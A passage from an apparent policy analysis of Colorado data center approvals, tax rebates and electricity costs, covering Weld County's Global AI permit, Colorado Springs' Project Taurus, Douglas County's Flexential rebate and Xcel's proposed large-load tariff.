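The company could still work on the buildings in the meantime. The site already had an approved plan and building permits, and "you're allowed to do a lot on a building you already have," planning manager Angela Snyder told The Collegian, Colorado State University's student newspaper. But her department put the permits for data center work on hold until Global AI complied with the new ordinance.

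Global AI did some of that work anyway, according to county documents that Colorado Public Radio obtained. The county issued repeated stop-work orders. By August 3 it had also cited the company for unpermitted work, and inspectors planned to return to check whether Global AI had corrected several building code violations (Heltzell, *Weld cites GlobalAI for unpermitted work at data-center site*, 2026). The company planned to appeal the citations, but by August 20 it had dropped the appeal and agreed to correct the violations (Heltzell, *GlobalAI drops Weld appeal, will work to cure violations*, 2026).

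The Collegian describes the unauthorized work only as construction relating to the data center, so it is unclear how much Global AI built without permission. The project was probably well advanced, since the company's chief operating officer said on September 9, the day the commissioners voted on the permit, that the first data hall could be running before the end of the year.

### The permit and its conditions

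The county received more than 400 written comments before the vote, and most of the speakers at the daylong hearing opposed the project. All five commissioners approved it (Wilson, 2026, *Weld County commissioners approve permit for Global AI data center*). James, who by then chaired the board, said the data center would reuse "an industrial facility that has been vacant for years."

The permit requires closed-loop cooling, which James had wanted for every data center in the county. The company expects to fill the system once with about 65,000 gallons and add about 6,500 gallons a year. The permit also requires the company to keep noise at existing levels around the site and post a bond to pay for dismantling the data center when it closes. The ordinance requires neither closed-loop cooling nor a bond, so the special review gave neighbors more protection than the ordinance alone.

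The electricity condition looks weaker. Poudre Valley Rural Electric Association, a cooperative, gave Global AI a letter saying it was ready to deliver 35 MW, enough for a first phase of 27.5 MW. Hugh Gottschalk, an attorney with the opponent Windsor Renewal, objected that the letter allocated no particular amount of power, covered only three years and did not explain how the power would reach the site. Wilson does not resolve the disagreement over the amount. But the ordinance requires only a letter from the local provider and sets no minimum term, so even a three-year commitment could satisfy it.

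The water supply was also uncertain shortly before the hearing. Greeley was supplying the site under a contract that ends in March 2027, and The Collegian found no named supplier after that. Both Greeley and Windsor had shown interest in providing water if Global AI agreed to annexation. Windsor's mayor wrote in April that the town could serve the site once the company signed an agreement on future annexation. If either annexes the land, it will take over zoning from the county, and it is unclear who would then enforce the county's permit conditions.

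### Petitions, a lawsuit and a land sale

In late September, after the commissioners' vote, a group called Protect Our Water and Energy Resources began collecting signatures for two ballot measures, according to *Weld County Citizens Collecting Signatures to Block Data Center* (Woodruff, 2026). One would let voters overturn Global AI's permit. The other would bar the county from issuing an occupancy permit to any data center unless voters approved it first.

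Each measure needed 9,103 valid signatures. Heltzell reported in *Citizen-led petitions target Weld, Greeley actions* (2026) that petitioners had turned in tens of thousands by October 19. If enough are valid, the county charter requires the board to call a special election within 60 days. It is unclear whether the county has accepted the petitions or scheduled a vote.

The second measure would change the county's whole approach. Voters could reject a data center designed to stay within a noise limit, even after the developer had paid for construction.

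The owner of the neighboring industrial park sued, accusing the commissioners of manipulating county rules, ignoring construction violations and improperly helping Global AI win approval, according to *Landowner alleges Weld County commissioners bent rules for data center project* (Dunn, 2026). The real estate company Broe, whose industrial park adjoins the site, had also opposed the permit at the September hearing. Its senior vice president of development, Marc Savela, said "People do not want to live next to data centers" and pointed to 600 undeveloped acres just west of the site that are meant for 2,000 homes.

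Broe has since ended its opposition. Entities associated with Global AI bought 431 acres near the site for $62 million from one of the project's most prominent opponents, according to *GlobalAI buys Windsor land for $62M as Broe ends data-center opposition* (Heltzell, 2026). That is about $144,000 an acre, compared with the roughly $36,000 an acre Global AI paid for its original land, buildings included. The new land may be worth more, but a company with a half-built data center also had good reason to pay extra to end a dispute.

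The sale may resolve Broe's complaint without helping people who live nearby, and Global AI is unlikely to buy out everyone who has concerns. Jeanette Rampone Gulder, who lives about two miles from the site, told KUNC she was worried about noise, water and the wildlife along the Poudre River Trail.

### Project Taurus in Colorado Springs

The disputed site in Colorado Springs is also an old industrial building, a former Intel chip plant near Garden of the Gods Road. Raeden, a California developer, wants to convert the building, which has about 451,000 square feet, into a data center and lease it to AI companies. The plan, known as Project Taurus, has a first phase of about 50 MW, with 30 backup generators and 36 air-cooled chillers, according to Hoodline's *Colorado Springs Fast-Tracks Project Taurus AI Data Hub As Neighbors Plot Showdown* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of other news reports.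 Raeden proposed sound walls to keep its equipment within the city's noise limits.

Hundreds of residents attended meetings about the project in April. Raeden co-founder Jason Green said he had never encountered so much public opposition, according to Axios' *Revolt over data center points to rising resistance in Colorado Springs* (2026). He told residents that the closed-loop cooling system would need only an initial 200,000 gallons of water. KOAA later reported that the project could use 200,000 gallons a day, almost certainly confusing the initial fill with daily use.

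City staff approved the plan on June 11. They treated it as a change to the existing development plan for the building, which is in a business park zone, according to KRDO's *'Project Taurus' data center moves forward*. The decision required no council vote, as with CoreSite's building in Denver, but neighbors in Colorado Springs could appeal, and several groups did.

The planning commission heard the appeals in a 14-hour session in July, then rejected them 6–2. KOAA reports that Caitlin Quander, Raeden's attorney, told the commissioners the question was whether staff had properly reviewed and approved the change to the plan. By that standard, the appeals could fail even if the site was a poor place for a data center. Ron Graham-Becker, who led one of the appeals, thought inflammatory comments late in the day had distracted from his group's evidence.

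Two groups appealed to the city council, which met on September 17. The city had planned to hear up to 120 members of the public for two minutes each. The council postponed the appeals until April 13, 2027, leaving Project Taurus without a final decision, and Raeden was "evaluating" its partnership afterward, according to Vanderburg (2026), in *Data center developer says it is 'evaluating' partnership after tense Colorado Springs*.

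If the council keeps to that date, Raeden will have waited ten months since staff approved its plan, about as long as Jefferson County's moratorium lasts. Colorado Springs never adopted a pause, but the result is much the same for Raeden, except that the developer had already spent money on an application.

### The city's August standards

Between the July hearing and the council meeting, Colorado Springs issued six standards for data centers and other large electricity users. "Data centers will not be approved by default," the city said, according to KRDO's *Colorado Springs releases standards for data center development*. A developer must show that its project meets the standards and that the benefits outweigh the harm.

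Colorado Springs' most detailed standard covers electricity. The city expects developers to pay for new infrastructure and the capacity it reserves for them, sign long-term service agreements, and provide financial guarantees. The city owns its electric utility, as Longmont does, so it can put these terms in a contract before it supplies any power. Large water users must show that the city can serve them without harming its long-term supply. To protect neighborhoods, the city may ask for setbacks, noise reduction and independent technical studies.

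These standards leave more to judgment than Weld County's do. The city also wants projects to provide "lasting value," which officials can't measure the way they can measure whether noise at a property line exceeds 65 decibels. This flexibility lets officials reject a bad project that meets every numerical limit, but it also makes it harder for a company to know in advance whether it will qualify.

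The standards may not help the neighbors who prompted them. The city describes the standards as a framework for future projects, and staff had approved Project Taurus two months earlier. If Quander is right that the appeal concerns only whether staff followed the rules, the council may have to judge the project by the rules in force in June.

Mayor Yemi Mobolade has at least shown that the city will refuse some data centers. He rejected one proposed near the airport, which KOAA discovered through an open records request and reported in November (Zimmerman, 2026, *News5 Investigates learns Colorado Springs mayor rejected proposed data center*). The refusal is consistent with the promise not to approve projects by default, but less so with the city's promise that residents can learn about proposals and take part in reviewing them.

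### How conditions could help both sides

Developers can learn from Weld County's ordinance, before buying land, which zones allow data centers, which documents they need and how loud the equipment may be. When Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition criticized moratoria, he asked local governments for rules like these. Global AI got its permit about four and a half months after applying, despite hundreds of objections. A company with the same plan could not have applied in Denver during those months.

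Conditions can also give neighbors binding commitments, provided the government sets those conditions before it grants the permit. Residents of Elyria-Swansea sought such commitments from CoreSite too late. Weld County's commissioners could refuse Global AI a permit unless it accepted closed-loop cooling, a noise limit and a bond. A moratorium would have kept the data center out for about a year without securing any of those terms.

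The approach also suits Weld County's economy. The county has long depended on farming and on oil and gas, and it now wants to add data centers and AI, according to CBS News' *Northern Colorado's Weld County sees data and AI centers as major part*. When The Collegian asked why there was no moratorium, Snyder said the county was "very pro-business" and mentioned its power plants, landfills and oil and gas companies. Eisenbraun expects data centers to pay a lot of property tax while adding little traffic. The county is used to regulating drilling sites, so it may reasonably think it can handle data centers too.

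Logan County reached a similar position through the pause it lifted in February 2026. Its rules cover battery storage and large solar farms as well as data centers, according to Big Pivots' *What triggered Denver's moratorium?* (2026). Logan County officials expected a project worth perhaps $15 billion on wheat fields. Weld County's ban on data centers in its agricultural zone would probably rule out a similar project there. It is unclear whether the developer has since applied to Logan County, so it is too early to tell whether the county's rules can attract an investment of that size or control its effects.

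### Whether the county will enforce its conditions

Opponents reply that conditions protect nobody unless the government enforces them. They have good reason to worry, because Global AI did data center work while its permits were on hold, and the county had to order it to stop more than once. Bonnie Jackson, a Weld County resident, told The Collegian she hoped the company would face more than "a fine that they surely can pay."

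Global AI received its permit three weeks after it agreed to correct its violations. Some commissioners questioned its record but said the application satisfied the county's rules, according to The Energy Mag's *Global AI Wins Colorado Data Center Permit Amid Power, Water Disputes*. Judging the application by those rules is defensible, because a county that refuses permits to companies it distrusts can easily become arbitrary. But Global AI seems to have faced few consequences for building early, and it is unclear whether inspectors had confirmed the corrections before the vote. Requiring that confirmation before scheduling a hearing would give the next developer a stronger reason to wait for a permit before building.

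Inspectors found the violations, the planning department withheld permits, and the company gave up its appeal, so the neighboring landowner's lawsuit was wrong to allege that the county simply ignored them. The lawsuit's other accusations are harder to judge, and the plaintiff had its own land to protect. Still, the county's enthusiasm for the project makes the suspicion understandable. Eisenbraun, whose department was reviewing the application, told KUNC in May that he hoped the data center would be "great for the county as a whole."

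Enforcement matters more for some conditions than for others. Inspectors can check the cooling system when the company installs it, and replacing it later with one that uses more water would be expensive and hard to hide. The county can collect the bond before the data center opens. Chillers, however, can get louder as the company adds servers or the weather gets hotter. An early noise study for Global AI projected that the chillers would greatly exceed the limit for nearby homes and businesses without significant changes. The company has since updated its analysis, but someone will have to keep measuring the noise after the building opens.

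Water use also needs checking over time. Melinda Laituri, a professor emeritus of geography at Colorado State University, told The Collegian that she would question any estimate presented without its underlying data. Weld County does not supply the site's water, so it will depend on a city or water district for the meter readings. Colorado Springs is better placed to get these readings because it owns the utility that would serve Project Taurus. But the city wrote its standards only after staff had approved the first project.

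Weld County may face its largest enforcement problem if Global AI expands. Woodruff reports that the company has long-term plans for up to 1,000 MW at the site, while Wilson calls that figure a 2029 goal for its whole network. Even a much smaller expansion would need more electricity than the 35 MW in the cooperative's letter. The commissioners approved a data center covering about 41 acres, but since its December purchase the company and its associates control almost 870 acres.

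## Whether the revenue and jobs justify a tax break

Weld County got a bond and closed-loop cooling from Global AI in return for a permit. Douglas County's rebate for Flexential has no similar reported terms. The case for the rebate therefore depends on how much tax revenue and how many jobs the Parker data center will bring, and on whether the company would have brought them without it.

### What the rebate is worth

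The estimated $19 million averages about $543,000 a year for 35 years. The county would return much of it decades from now, so the total overstates the cost in today's money. If the county rebated the same amount every year, the total would be worth about $10.1 million today at a 4 percent discount rate. The true figure may be lower because Flexential is opening only 9 of the building's 22.5 MW at first, so the early rebates will probably be small.

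The later years of the rebate cost the county a lot for how little they influence the company, because businesses usually discount future money more steeply than governments do. At a 10 percent discount rate, Flexential would value the 35 years at about $5.2 million, roughly half of what they cost the county. A ten-year rebate would cost the county about $4.4 million in today's money and be worth $3.3 million to the company, which is almost two-thirds of the benefit for less than half the cost. Both discount rates are assumptions, but the pattern holds whenever the company's rate is well above the county's.

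### How much equipment $19 million implies

Douglas County's own levy for 2025 was 19.774 mills, according to its *Top 10 Taxpayers by Authority by Tax Year*. That year the levy applied to 27 percent of the equipment's value, according to *2024 Extraordinary Session Update*, a memo from the state's property tax administrator (Groff, 2024). Most of Flexential's equipment will arrive in 2027 or later, when the share will be 25 percent. At that share and the 2025 levy, a yearly tax of $543,000 implies equipment worth about $110 million in an average year. At 27 percent, it would be $102 million.

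Flexential and its suppliers would have to buy considerably more than that, since equipment loses value every year. Staff at Douglas County (2024) estimated that the rebates for EdgeConneX's two prospective tenants would total $16.3 million over 35 years for $200 million of equipment and $65.2 million for $800 million, or about 8 cents per dollar of equipment in both cases. At that ratio, $19 million corresponds to about $233 million of equipment at its purchase price. The $110 million and $233 million figures are compatible if staff expected the equipment to be worth a little under half its original cost in a typical year, which seems reasonable for servers that operators keep replacing.

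If the estimate is right, the Parker building's equipment will be worth more than the equipment in any account the county assessed itself in 2025. County tax records show that the largest of those accounts, at $91.2 million, belonged to the medical technology company Terumo BCT. The second largest, at $60.7 million, was for Flexential's existing data center on South Peoria Street in Englewood, and the county's tax on that equipment was $324,000 before any rebate.

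The same records list two other owners of equipment at the Peoria Street address, JPMorgan Chase and a firm called Tech Finance. Together they had $34 million of equipment there, and the county's levy on it would be about $182,000. So other companies probably keep their own servers in Flexential's buildings. If they do the same in Parker and ask for rebates, the county could give up much more than $19 million.

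### The cost of each job

Sixteen jobs for $19 million works out to $1.19 million per job, or about $34,000 per job per year. The project's planning documents had forecast 30 to 50 operations jobs, according to Hoodline's *Parker's $192 Million AI Data Fortress Rises* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. Flexential confirmed the figure of 16 to KOAA in August. That is just over half of the lowest forecast, though it may count only the staff for the first phase.

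The Kroger deal that Joe Lugo cited for comparison, $3 million for 250 jobs, works out to $12,000 per job, about a hundredth of Flexential's figure. Lugo was speaking from memory, and KOAA did not report any confirmation of the deal, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. The comparison also makes the supermarket look better than it should, because a new store takes much of its business from nearby stores, which may then need fewer workers, while a data center can serve customers anywhere. But even if nine in ten of the jobs at Kroger's King Soopers store had moved from other stores, each new job would have cost $120,000, still a tenth as much as a Flexential job in Parker.

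The industry says data centers create far more work than their own payrolls suggest. CoreSite's *Community Questions*, a leaflet about its north Denver building, says each direct job supports more than six elsewhere. Applied to Parker, that ratio would mean about 112 jobs at $170,000 each. The Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-085* (2024), a bill for a data center tax break, cited a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that a typical large data center supports 157 local jobs, including those in its supply chain, and $7.8 million in wages, or about $50,000 per job.

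These estimates show that electricians and equipment suppliers benefit too, but they are less useful for judging a rebate. Many of those people would have found other work, and some live outside the county that gives up the tax. Construction jobs are also temporary. CoreSite counted 175 construction jobs while it was building in Denver and expects about 20 long-term employees.

Texas has far more experience than Colorado with local tax breaks for data centers. Cobler and Keemahill (2026), in *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers*, examined 53 local agreements covering 34 data centers. The companies guaranteed 465 jobs, or about 14 per data center. The forgone tax comes to more than $2.1 million per guaranteed job. Actual employment is probably higher, since roughly half of the agreements had no job terms.

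| Deal | Tax relief | Jobs | Relief per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexential, Parker | $19 million | 16 | $1.19 million |
| Flexential, at the earlier forecast | $19 million | 30 to 50 | $380,000 to $633,000 |
| EdgeConneX's two prospective tenants | $81.5 million | 6 to 8 | $10.2 million to $13.6 million |
| CoreSite, Denver (withdrawn) | Up to $9 million | Up to 75 | $120,000 |
| Texas, 53 agreements | More than $1 billion | 465 guaranteed | More than $2.1 million |
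| Kroger, as Lugo recalled it | $3 million | 250 | $12,000 |

Flexential's deal is not especially expensive for a data center, but it compares badly with almost any other way of paying for jobs. A county therefore shouldn't use employment to justify a data center tax break, and any good case for one has to rest on revenue.

### What Parker expects to collect

The town expects the data center to bring in $1.5 million to $1.7 million a year from a 7 percent fee on electric bills. That is about three times the county's average yearly rebate, so at first glance the public gains much more than it gives up.

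The forecast is optimistic about how much electricity the building will use. For the town to collect $1.5 million to $1.7 million a year at 7 percent, the site's electric bills would have to total $21.4 million to $24.3 million. Running 22.5 MW for all 8,760 hours in a year takes about 197 million kWh, which works out to 10.9 to 12.3 cents per kWh. At prices in that range, the town gets the forecast revenue only if the building draws close to 22.5 MW day and night.

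Data centers rarely run at full power. CoreSite says its data centers use about 50 percent of their design power on average, because customers don't all need their maximum at once. CoreSite made this claim while trying to reassure neighbors about electricity and water, so it had a reason to stress low use, but the explanation is plausible for any building with many tenants. If Parker's data center runs at half of 22.5 MW, the fee would bring in $750,000 to $850,000.

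| Average power draw | Yearly fee revenue for Parker |
|---|---|
| 22.5 MW | $1.5 million to $1.7 million |
| 11.25 MW | $750,000 to $850,000 |
| 9 MW (the first phase in full use) | $600,000 to $680,000 |
| 4.5 MW (the first phase at half use) | $300,000 to $340,000 |

Ocolo's *Denver-Parker*, a directory page, could make the town's forecast more plausible. It describes the 22.5 MW as "critical load," which normally means power for the computers alone, not cooling. If the whole building used 1.3 times as much power as its computers, it could reach the town's forecast with the computers at about 77 percent of capacity instead of 100. That is still high for a building that will open in phases.

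Even a small fee would be worthwhile for Parker because the town gives up nothing through the county's rebate. But Douglas County returns the equipment tax and receives none of the town's fee, so its commissioners can count the fee as a benefit to some of their constituents but not as revenue for the county's budget.

The Douglas County School District also keeps its tax. Its 2025 levies total 45.5 mills, more than twice the county's, and would raise about $1.25 million a year on the equipment implied by the $19 million estimate. This is larger and probably steadier than the fee, although it too depends on Flexential filling the building with equipment.

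### What Virginia's windfall shows about the equipment tax

Supporters of data centers often point to Loudoun County, in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. *The Data Center Dividend* (2019), an article in the industry publication Data Center Frontier, reports that as the buildings there filled up, the county collected $195.2 million from its tax on business computer equipment in fiscal year 2018, compared with the $154.9 million it had budgeted. The county then cut the property tax rate and increased school funding by $76 million. Matthew Letourneau, a county supervisor, put the average homeowner's saving at more than $1,000. Mangum Economics, a research firm, estimated that data centers paid Loudoun about $9.50 in tax for every dollar the county spent on them.

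Part of the reason is that data centers employ so few people, usually 20 to 50 per building, according to the article. They therefore add little traffic and few children to the schools. This is an advantage for a government that wants revenue, even though the small workforce is a drawback when the purpose of a tax break is to attract jobs.

Loudoun's windfall came from a tax on computer equipment, the kind of tax Douglas County has agreed to return. Virginia gives data centers a break on state sales and use tax, but Loudoun still taxes their servers every year. A Colorado county that cites Loudoun as a model but waives its own equipment tax gives up the main source of that revenue.

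A Colorado county would not have matched Loudoun's results. Loudoun taxed equipment at $4.20 per $100 of value in 2019. Douglas County's levy applies to 25 percent of the value, so it comes to about 49 cents per $100. Loudoun's revenue helps pay for schools, so a fairer comparison adds the Douglas County School District's levies, which bring the total to about $1.63. Northern Virginia as a whole also had more than 1,000 MW of data centers in 2019, over 40 times the capacity of the Parker building.

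Aurora City Manager Jason Batchelor told the council in August that data centers had generated more than $24 million in city revenue, according to Sentinel Colorado, but it is unclear over what period. Averaged across the city's nine established data centers, that is about $2.7 million each if the city collected it in one year, or about $270,000 each per year if it took ten. The higher average would be a serious reason to avoid driving the industry away, as the moratorium's opponents argued, but the lower one is less than the tax on Flexential's equipment in Englewood.

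### What happens to nearby homes

Gail McDonnell told the Douglas County commissioners that property values would fall. Research on data centers and property values does not yet show whether she is right. *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists guide for local governments, examines trends in the taxable values of data centers from 2021 to 2026, but not the values of neighboring homes. It covers six places, including Loudoun County and the counties around Phoenix and Atlanta. Some of them had incomplete data, and the guide describes its numbers as early indicators. It also leaves out taxes on equipment, so its figures are of little use for estimating the revenue Douglas County is returning.

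The federation advises governments to consider possible losses to nearby homeowners before agreeing to a deal. Those losses could matter a great deal to residents but barely affect a county's budget. Suppose a data center lowers the value of a $700,000 house by 5 percent. The owner loses $35,000, while Douglas County loses about $42 a year in tax under the state's residential assessment rules for 2026. Across 1,000 such houses, the owners would lose $35 million and the county about $42,000 a year, which is less than a tenth of the average rebate.

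Nobody has shown that the Parker building will lower property values by 5 percent, or at all. But if commissioners look only at the county's revenue, they could miss a large cost to people living nearby.

### Whether Flexential needed the rebate

This revenue is a reason for the rebate only if Flexential would not have come without it. If the company would have come anyway, then without the rebate the town would still collect its fee and the schools their tax, and the county would have $543,000 more each year.

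When the commissioners voted, PCL Construction had already moved on to the building's electrical and cooling systems, having finished the structure almost five months earlier, on March 17, 2026. The developer told the Denver Business Journal that it could "sell the entire site today," Hoodline reports. When Flexential announced the project, it planned to begin leasing space in the second half of 2024, and Chris Downie of Flexential called the building "a cornerstone of our strategy," according to Connect CRE. A company doesn't usually give up a project that important over a tax that amounts to less than 3 percent of the electric bill implied by the town's forecast. The rebate is worth about 0.3 cents per kWh at the forecast usage, so a small difference in power prices would matter just as much.

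If the assessor values the land and building at $100 million, the rebate makes financial sense for the county only if the chance of losing the project without it was above 52 percent. The county keeps its tax on the land and building, which would be about $494,000 a year at that value. With the rebate, the county is certain to collect that amount. Without it, the county would also collect $543,000 on equipment if Flexential went ahead, but would collect nothing if Flexential did not. Valuing the property at its full construction cost of $192 million lowers the threshold to 36 percent.

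A commissioner might reasonably also count the schools' tax on the equipment and the town's fee with the building at half power, which lowers the threshold to about 18 percent. This is the best argument for offering tax breaks early. Even a one-in-five chance that a data center will go elsewhere may make it worthwhile, for the local governments as a whole, to give up the county's share of one tax. This calculation excludes the cost of public services, which would raise the threshold somewhat.

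By August 2026 the building's structure was complete, and the chance that Flexential would abandon it was surely far below 18 percent. The chance was higher in March 2025, when the commissioners told staff to proceed with an agreement. If the commissioners still worried in 2026 that Flexential would put some of its equipment in another building, a smaller or shorter rebate could have addressed that.

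Tax breaks can change decisions when companies are still choosing a location. Washington State let its data center incentives lapse in 2011, and developers quickly moved their projects to Oregon. According to Data Center Frontier, Washington's Department of Commerce concluded in 2018 that western Washington had "ceded its leadership" in data centers to urban Oregon. Unlike those developers, Flexential had already chosen its location, in Parker.

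### CoreSite built without its tax break

Denver's economic development office proposed to return half of the sales and use tax from building and equipping CoreSite's campus, up to $9 million. The agreement would have lasted 15 years, or until the company reached the cap, according to Data Center Dynamics. City staff expected an investment of up to $2.25 billion and more than $200 million in additional local tax over 20 years, 9News reported. By those estimates, Denver would have given back less than 5 percent of the tax that it and other local bodies gained.

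Council members asked about the project's water and energy use, and CoreSite withdrew the request but went on to build the data center. The company had said it would do so, according to Government Technology's *Denver Data Center Won’t Pursue Tax Breaks Amid Concern*, though it did not rule out seeking support for later phases.

Denver would have paid up to $9 million for a building it got anyway. One case doesn't prove that every such request is unnecessary, and CoreSite, which already had two data centers in Denver, may have been unusually committed to the city. But its decision to build without the tax break is better evidence than a company's own statement that it needs help. It also makes the proposed deal's cost-benefit figures less impressive, because the $200 million didn't depend on the $9 million.

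CoreSite's leaflet for residents still uses the $200 million revenue estimate, which covers all three planned buildings. The company has committed to build only one of them. If revenue rises in proportion to power, that 18 MW building would account for about $55 million of the $200 million. The city's forecast of 75 jobs was also for the full campus.

### If the rebate is general tax policy

The Douglas County commissioners can accept all of these numbers and still defend their vote as relief from a bad tax.

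The commissioners could instead have cut the county's equipment tax by about 4 percent for every business, for what Flexential's rebate will cost in an average year. Most businesses would have saved very little, but the cut would have helped established companies that cannot qualify for an individual agreement.

Existing general relief, in the form of equipment tax credits across the county, totaled a little over $8.7 million in the eight years ending in 2023, according to the Douglas County Economic Development Corporation, or about $1.1 million a year. One data center will now receive roughly half that much annually. If a board objects to the tax in principle, raising the $100,000 exemption would serve that principle better than signing agreements with the companies that own the most equipment.

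### Better terms elsewhere

Douglas County gave a company the legal maximum, but other governments have negotiated smaller tax breaks. *Massive data center wins local tax break* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the developer of "The Barn", a data center project in Michigan, asked Saline Township for a tax break worth $147 million. The township approved one about one-ninth that size.

Closer to Parker, the city of Littleton tested whether a developer needed its help. A company redeveloping an industrial property for a Costco and other shops asked for $29.5 million in sales tax rebates. Two economic consultants analyzed the request and found it justified, partly because of high land costs, according to the City of Littleton's *2024 Incentive Report*. Consultants can be wrong, and a city that wants a project may hope for a particular answer, but a developer has to show its costs in such a review.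 KOAA's account of the Douglas County meeting doesn't mention a similar study.

Some communities have negotiated payments from developers. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, has an agreement for $20 million from two AI data center campuses, with half going to a foundation and half to a clean energy fund. The Federation of American Scientists obtained nine other agreements through public records requests and found that eight of the ten included public improvements. It also warns governments to compare what they receive with what they give up. For example, if a tax break saves a developer $90 a year for ten years, the developer must put at least $900 into a community fund for the government to break even. By the same arithmetic, Flexential would have to contribute $19 million over the life of its rebate.

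An interviewee in local government told the federation that officials should understand their taxes before they negotiate, because "if you give away the store," the main reason for wanting a data center is gone. The same person also said incentives are necessary. The two statements are consistent if an incentive is smaller than the revenue it secures and the government offers it before the company commits.

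Two-thirds of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a measure that requires a public vote before the city can offer a data center developer a tax incentive. To win over residents in De Soto, Kansas, the developer Digital Realty has offered them utility and property tax credits of $1,000 each for ten years, according to CBS News' *Data center developer offers residents of Kansas town $1,000 each* (2026). The amount Douglas County expects to return to Flexential in an average year would pay for the same offer to about 540 people.

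## Whether other customers pay for the electricity

Gail McDonnell told the Douglas County commissioners that the Parker data center would make residents' electric bills "increase tremendously." Electric cooperatives in South Carolina argue in *Data Center Rate Protects Co-op Members as Large Loads Grow in S.C* that a 200 MW data center pays some of the costs that families and small businesses would otherwise cover. A data center can raise or lower other customers' bills, depending on who pays for new equipment, how long it commits to stay and how much of its reserved power it uses.

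### How one large customer changes everyone's bill

The Colorado Sun explains that utilities traditionally recover the cost of new power plants and lines, plus a return on the investment, through customers' bills. Most of these costs are fixed, because the utility has to pay for a line whether or not customers use all of it. A data center adds to the fixed costs if the utility must build something to serve it, but it also pays a share of them. Other customers' bills fall if the data center pays more than it adds, and rise if it pays less.

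Suppose a utility has 100,000 customers and fixed costs of $100 million a year, so the average customer pays $1,000 a year toward them. Serving a new data center would add $20 million a year to those costs, with $15 million for power plants and $5 million for lines. At the utility's ordinary rates, the data center would contribute $24 million a year to fixed costs if it used all the power it reserved. It would also pay for the fuel used to generate its electricity.

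| What the data center does | Others' average bill | Others' average bill if it pays for the lines up front |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all the power it reserved | $960 | $910 |
| Uses half, but must pay for at least 80 percent | $1,008 | $958 |
| Uses half and pays only for that | $1,080 | $1,030 |
| Leaves without paying an exit fee | $1,200 | $1,150 |

In the first row, fixed costs rise to $120 million and the data center pays $24 million, which leaves $96 million for everyone else. If the data center uses and pays for only half its power, it pays $12 million and leaves $108 million. The average customer saves $40 a year in the first case and pays $80 more in the second. If the data center pays for the lines up front, every figure falls by $50, but customers still face higher bills if it leaves, because the utility still has to pay for the power plants.

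A data center can also raise bills even if it uses every kilowatt it reserved. Ordinary rates usually average the costs of old and new plants, so a customer who pays the same rate as everyone else may not cover what the utility spends to serve it. If the new plants cost $25 million a year instead of $15 million, the $960 in the first row becomes $1,060.

Cooperatives have been left with such costs before. According to CoBank, a lender to cooperatives, some large customers that grew quickly in the 1950s, 60s and 70s later closed or moved offshore. The cooperatives still had to pay for the equipment they had built, and rates rose for the remaining members.

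### What Flexential's promise covers in Parker

Jack Faunce, the Flexential vice president who answered residents at the August meeting, said the data center is next to the transmission station that will supply it. Speaking of CORE Electric Cooperative, he said, "We have written them a check already," according to KOAA. He said Flexential was paying for all the necessary upgrades and the lines to the site, and would then pay the full rate for its electricity.

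If Faunce is right, Parker belongs in the right-hand column of the table, where other customers are better protected. Faunce's promise to pay the full rate also suggests that Flexential isn't getting a discount. Some Colorado utilities do offer discounts. In April the state's Public Utilities Commission approved temporary ones for large businesses served by Black Hills Energy, the utility for the Pueblo area. To qualify, a business must show that the discount is decisive in its choice to locate or expand there, according to the commission's *Public Utilities Commission (PUC) Newsletter*.

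Faunce's answer did not cover the power plants, though. CORE has to produce or buy up to 22.5 MW for the building, and if new supplies cost more than the average that CORE's rates are based on, other members could pay the difference. It is also unclear whether Flexential agreed to a minimum bill, a contract length or an exit fee. The company is opening only 9 MW at first. If CORE arranges power for the whole building and the rest stays empty, a minimum bill would help protect its other members.

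Any increase in other customers' bills would probably be modest. At full power the building would use about 197 million kWh a year, so if each kWh cost CORE one cent more than Flexential paid for it, the shortfall would be about $2 million a year. Spread over 100,000 customers, that is about $20 each. A gap of three cents would cost them about $60 each. McDonnell is right that bills could rise, but this building alone is unlikely to cause a "tremendous" increase. Several similar projects could raise bills more, especially if CORE had to secure expensive new supplies for all of them at once.

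### The terms Xcel proposed

CORE's members depend on the terms their cooperative negotiated. For Xcel Energy's customers, the state commission is reviewing a large-load tariff, which sets special rates and contract terms for very large users. Xcel filed it on April 2, 2026, as the commission had ordered. In a November order, the Colorado Public Utilities Commission (2025) had warned that large customers without firm commitments could significantly raise existing customers' rates.

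The commission had reason to doubt that all the projected data centers would be built. The Sun reports that seven potential customers that had asked Xcel for 4,000 MW withdrew their requests within six months in 2024 and 2025, while more than a dozen new ones asked for 3,500 MW. Developers often approach several utilities to see which can connect them first. Xcel sought approval to add up to 14,000 MW of power plants for $22 billion, but the commission approved only 6,000 MW. If Xcel had built plants for customers who never came, its other customers could have had to pay for them.

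The tariff would make large customers commit before Xcel builds for them. Xcel could not count a data center in its forecasts until the developer had signed contracts and shown that it controlled the site.

| Subject | Xcel's proposal |
|---|---|
| Customers covered | New or expanding customers that need 50 MW or more |
| Cost of applying | About $600,000, including a $120,000 deposit and the cost of studies |
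| Contract length | At least 15 years, including up to five years to build up to full use |
| Minimum bill | Demand charges on at least 80 percent of the reserved capacity |
| Leaving early | 24 months' notice, plus the minimum bills for the rest of the contract |
| Reserving less power later | 24 months' notice, plus the resulting drop in minimum bills for the rest of the contract |
| Security deposit | Six months of operations |

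Customers pay an energy charge for the kilowatt-hours they use and a demand charge for the kilowatts they draw or reserve. A minimum demand charge is a suitable way to recover fixed costs, because the utility has to build enough capacity for a customer's highest demand even if the customer rarely reaches it.

The application cost will probably deter only the least serious developers, since it is about 0.3 percent of the reported cost of Flexential's building in Parker. A developer without a real project would find it much harder to sign the 15-year contract than to pay the application cost.

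Large customers would also pay for all the new power plants they need and for the lines that connect them to the grid. When an upgrade serves several customers, each data center would pay a monthly share. "This is specifically designed for them and is designed to protect the other customers," Jack Ihle, an Xcel vice president, told the Sun.

### What consumer advocates want changed

Joseph Pereira, who directs the state's Office of the Utility Consumer Advocate, called the tariff a good framework when Xcel released it. Danny Katz of the consumer group CoPIRG thought it was a good first step but said the commission should now "check Xcel's math." CoPIRG and AARP Colorado had started a campaign for stronger customer protections the day before the filing.

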